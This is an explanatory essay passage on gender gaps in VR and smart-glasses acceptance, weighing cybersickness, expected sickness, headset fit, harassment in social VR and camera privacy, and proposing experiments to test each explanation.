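Grassini and Laumann's review describes a study in which 54 men and 18 women tried a driving simulator. The women spent less time in it and were less keen to repeat the experience, but they enjoyed it about as much as the men. In a gynaecology course, however, women were more willing than men to use a simulator with a headset instead of on a screen.

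Mahling and colleagues found that among German medical students who took an emergency course in VR, women's sickness symptoms were not significantly worse than men's, although they tended that way. Yet women were clearly less positive about VR, by roughly half a standard deviation. Sickness may explain some of that gap, but a difference in symptoms too small to detect is unlikely to explain all of it.

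A survey of VR users by ULSE, a safety standards organisation, suggests that sickness may shorten sessions without making people give up VR. About 48% of women and 35% of men reported nausea. Similar shares used VR at least weekly (45% of women and 47% of men), but men were more likely to have sessions of one to two hours (30%, against 20% of women). ULSE's article doesn't give the sample size, and a survey of users leaves out people who gave up VR because it made them ill.

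A rough calculation shows how much sickness could explain. If women are sicker by a d of 0.4, and sickness and acceptance have a correlation of −0.3 (an assumed figure), sickness would lower women's acceptance relative to men's by:

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

In Bozkir and Kasneci's German study, the gender gap in intention to use XR glasses was at least 0.24. For sickness alone to produce that gap, the correlation between sickness and intention would have to be about −0.6, which is very strong for a link between a bodily symptom and an opinion.

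### People who have never worn a headset

Sickness is an even less likely explanation for that gap, because fewer than a fifth of the German participants had ever owned XR glasses. Many acceptance surveys show people a description or a video, and people who have never worn a headset can't dislike it for making them ill. Half of the German participants were also judging mixed reality glasses, which leave the real room visible and so should cause less conflict between what people see and what their bodies feel.

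People may still avoid VR because they expect to feel sick. In Science News' *Virtual reality has a motion sickness problem*, a writer prone to motion sickness in cars, planes and boats says she had deliberately avoided headsets until she had to write about them. Since more women than men suffer from motion sickness, more women have reason to avoid headsets.

Expecting to feel sick can also make people sicker. In Gottsacker and colleagues' study, this expectation was the strongest and most consistent predictor of sickness. They cite experiments in which warning people about side effects increased cybersickness, while a positively worded warning did not. Telling women that VR is worse for women could therefore widen the gap.

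An experiment could test the sickness explanation directly. Researchers would ask several hundred women and men how willing they are to use VR, randomly assign them to a gentle or a nauseating version of the same program, and then ask again. The versions could differ in how users move, since jumping from place to place caused fewer symptoms than simulated walking in the rehabilitation study. If sickness causes the gender gap in acceptance, the gap should be wider after the nauseating version than after the gentle one. If the gap was just as wide before anyone put on a headset, it would need another explanation, such as expected sickness or a general dislike of gadgets.

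Researchers could test fit in a similar way by setting the lenses slightly wrong for a random half of the women and a random half of the men. Stanney and colleagues instead compared people whose eyes happened to fit the headset with people whose eyes didn't, and those groups may differ in other ways.

### Harassment in social VR

In social VR, strangers meet as avatars (animated figures that follow their movements) and talk by voice. A woman's voice often reveals her gender, and another user can stand too close to her or grope her avatar. Because the headset shows her the scene from the avatar's eye level, this can seem to be happening to her, even though she feels no touch.

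In 2018, the researcher Jessica Outlaw surveyed more than 600 people who used VR regularly. Among the women, 49% said they had experienced sexual harassment in VR at least once. Among the men, 30% said they had encountered racist or homophobic comments and 20% said they had received violent comments or threats.

These figures show that harassment was common among respondents, but they don't measure how often it happened, because someone who had used VR every day for three years had far more chances to encounter it than a beginner. The survey also missed women who quit after a bad experience, but people with bad experiences may have been more eager to take part. Platforms have changed since then. In 2022, after women reported being groped, Meta introduced a "personal boundary" that keeps other avatars at a distance.

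Harassment is a plausible reason for women to avoid social VR, but it can't explain gender gaps in settings where users don't meet strangers. The medical students in the emergency course treated virtual patients, and the women were still less enthusiastic than the men. Among people who have never tried VR, harassment could affect attitudes only if they had heard about it.

A platform could measure how much harassment contributes to the gender gap in retention by switching on strict protections for a random half of new users. If harassment drives women away, the gap in who comes back a month later should be narrower in the protected half. Comparing women who chose the protections with women who didn't would be much less informative, because women who have already been harassed are more likely to switch them on.

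### Being filmed by smart glasses

Camera glasses look almost like ordinary glasses, and the small light that shows they are recording is easy to miss. In October 2025, the University of San Francisco warned students about a man wearing Meta's Ray-Ban glasses who was approaching women with unwanted comments and questions about dating. He was apparently posting the videos online.

Women have reason to worry about such encounters, and Security.org found that they were more likely than men to have privacy concerns about smart glasses. But some of these women may have been concerned about what the glasses record about their owner, so the finding doesn't show how many women fear being filmed by someone else.

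It is also unclear how that fear would affect acceptance. A woman might want camera glasses banned in changing rooms and still want a pair for herself. But if she thinks her glasses would make other people as uncomfortable as theirs make her, her intention to buy a pair should fall too.

A survey could separate these possibilities by asking a random half of respondents to imagine wearing the glasses and the other half to imagine sitting opposite a stranger who is wearing them. If women worry more than men about being filmed, the gender gap in discomfort should be wider in the second group. Researchers could also offer the same glasses with and without a camera. If the worry puts women off buying, the gender gap in intention to buy should be narrower for the pair without one.
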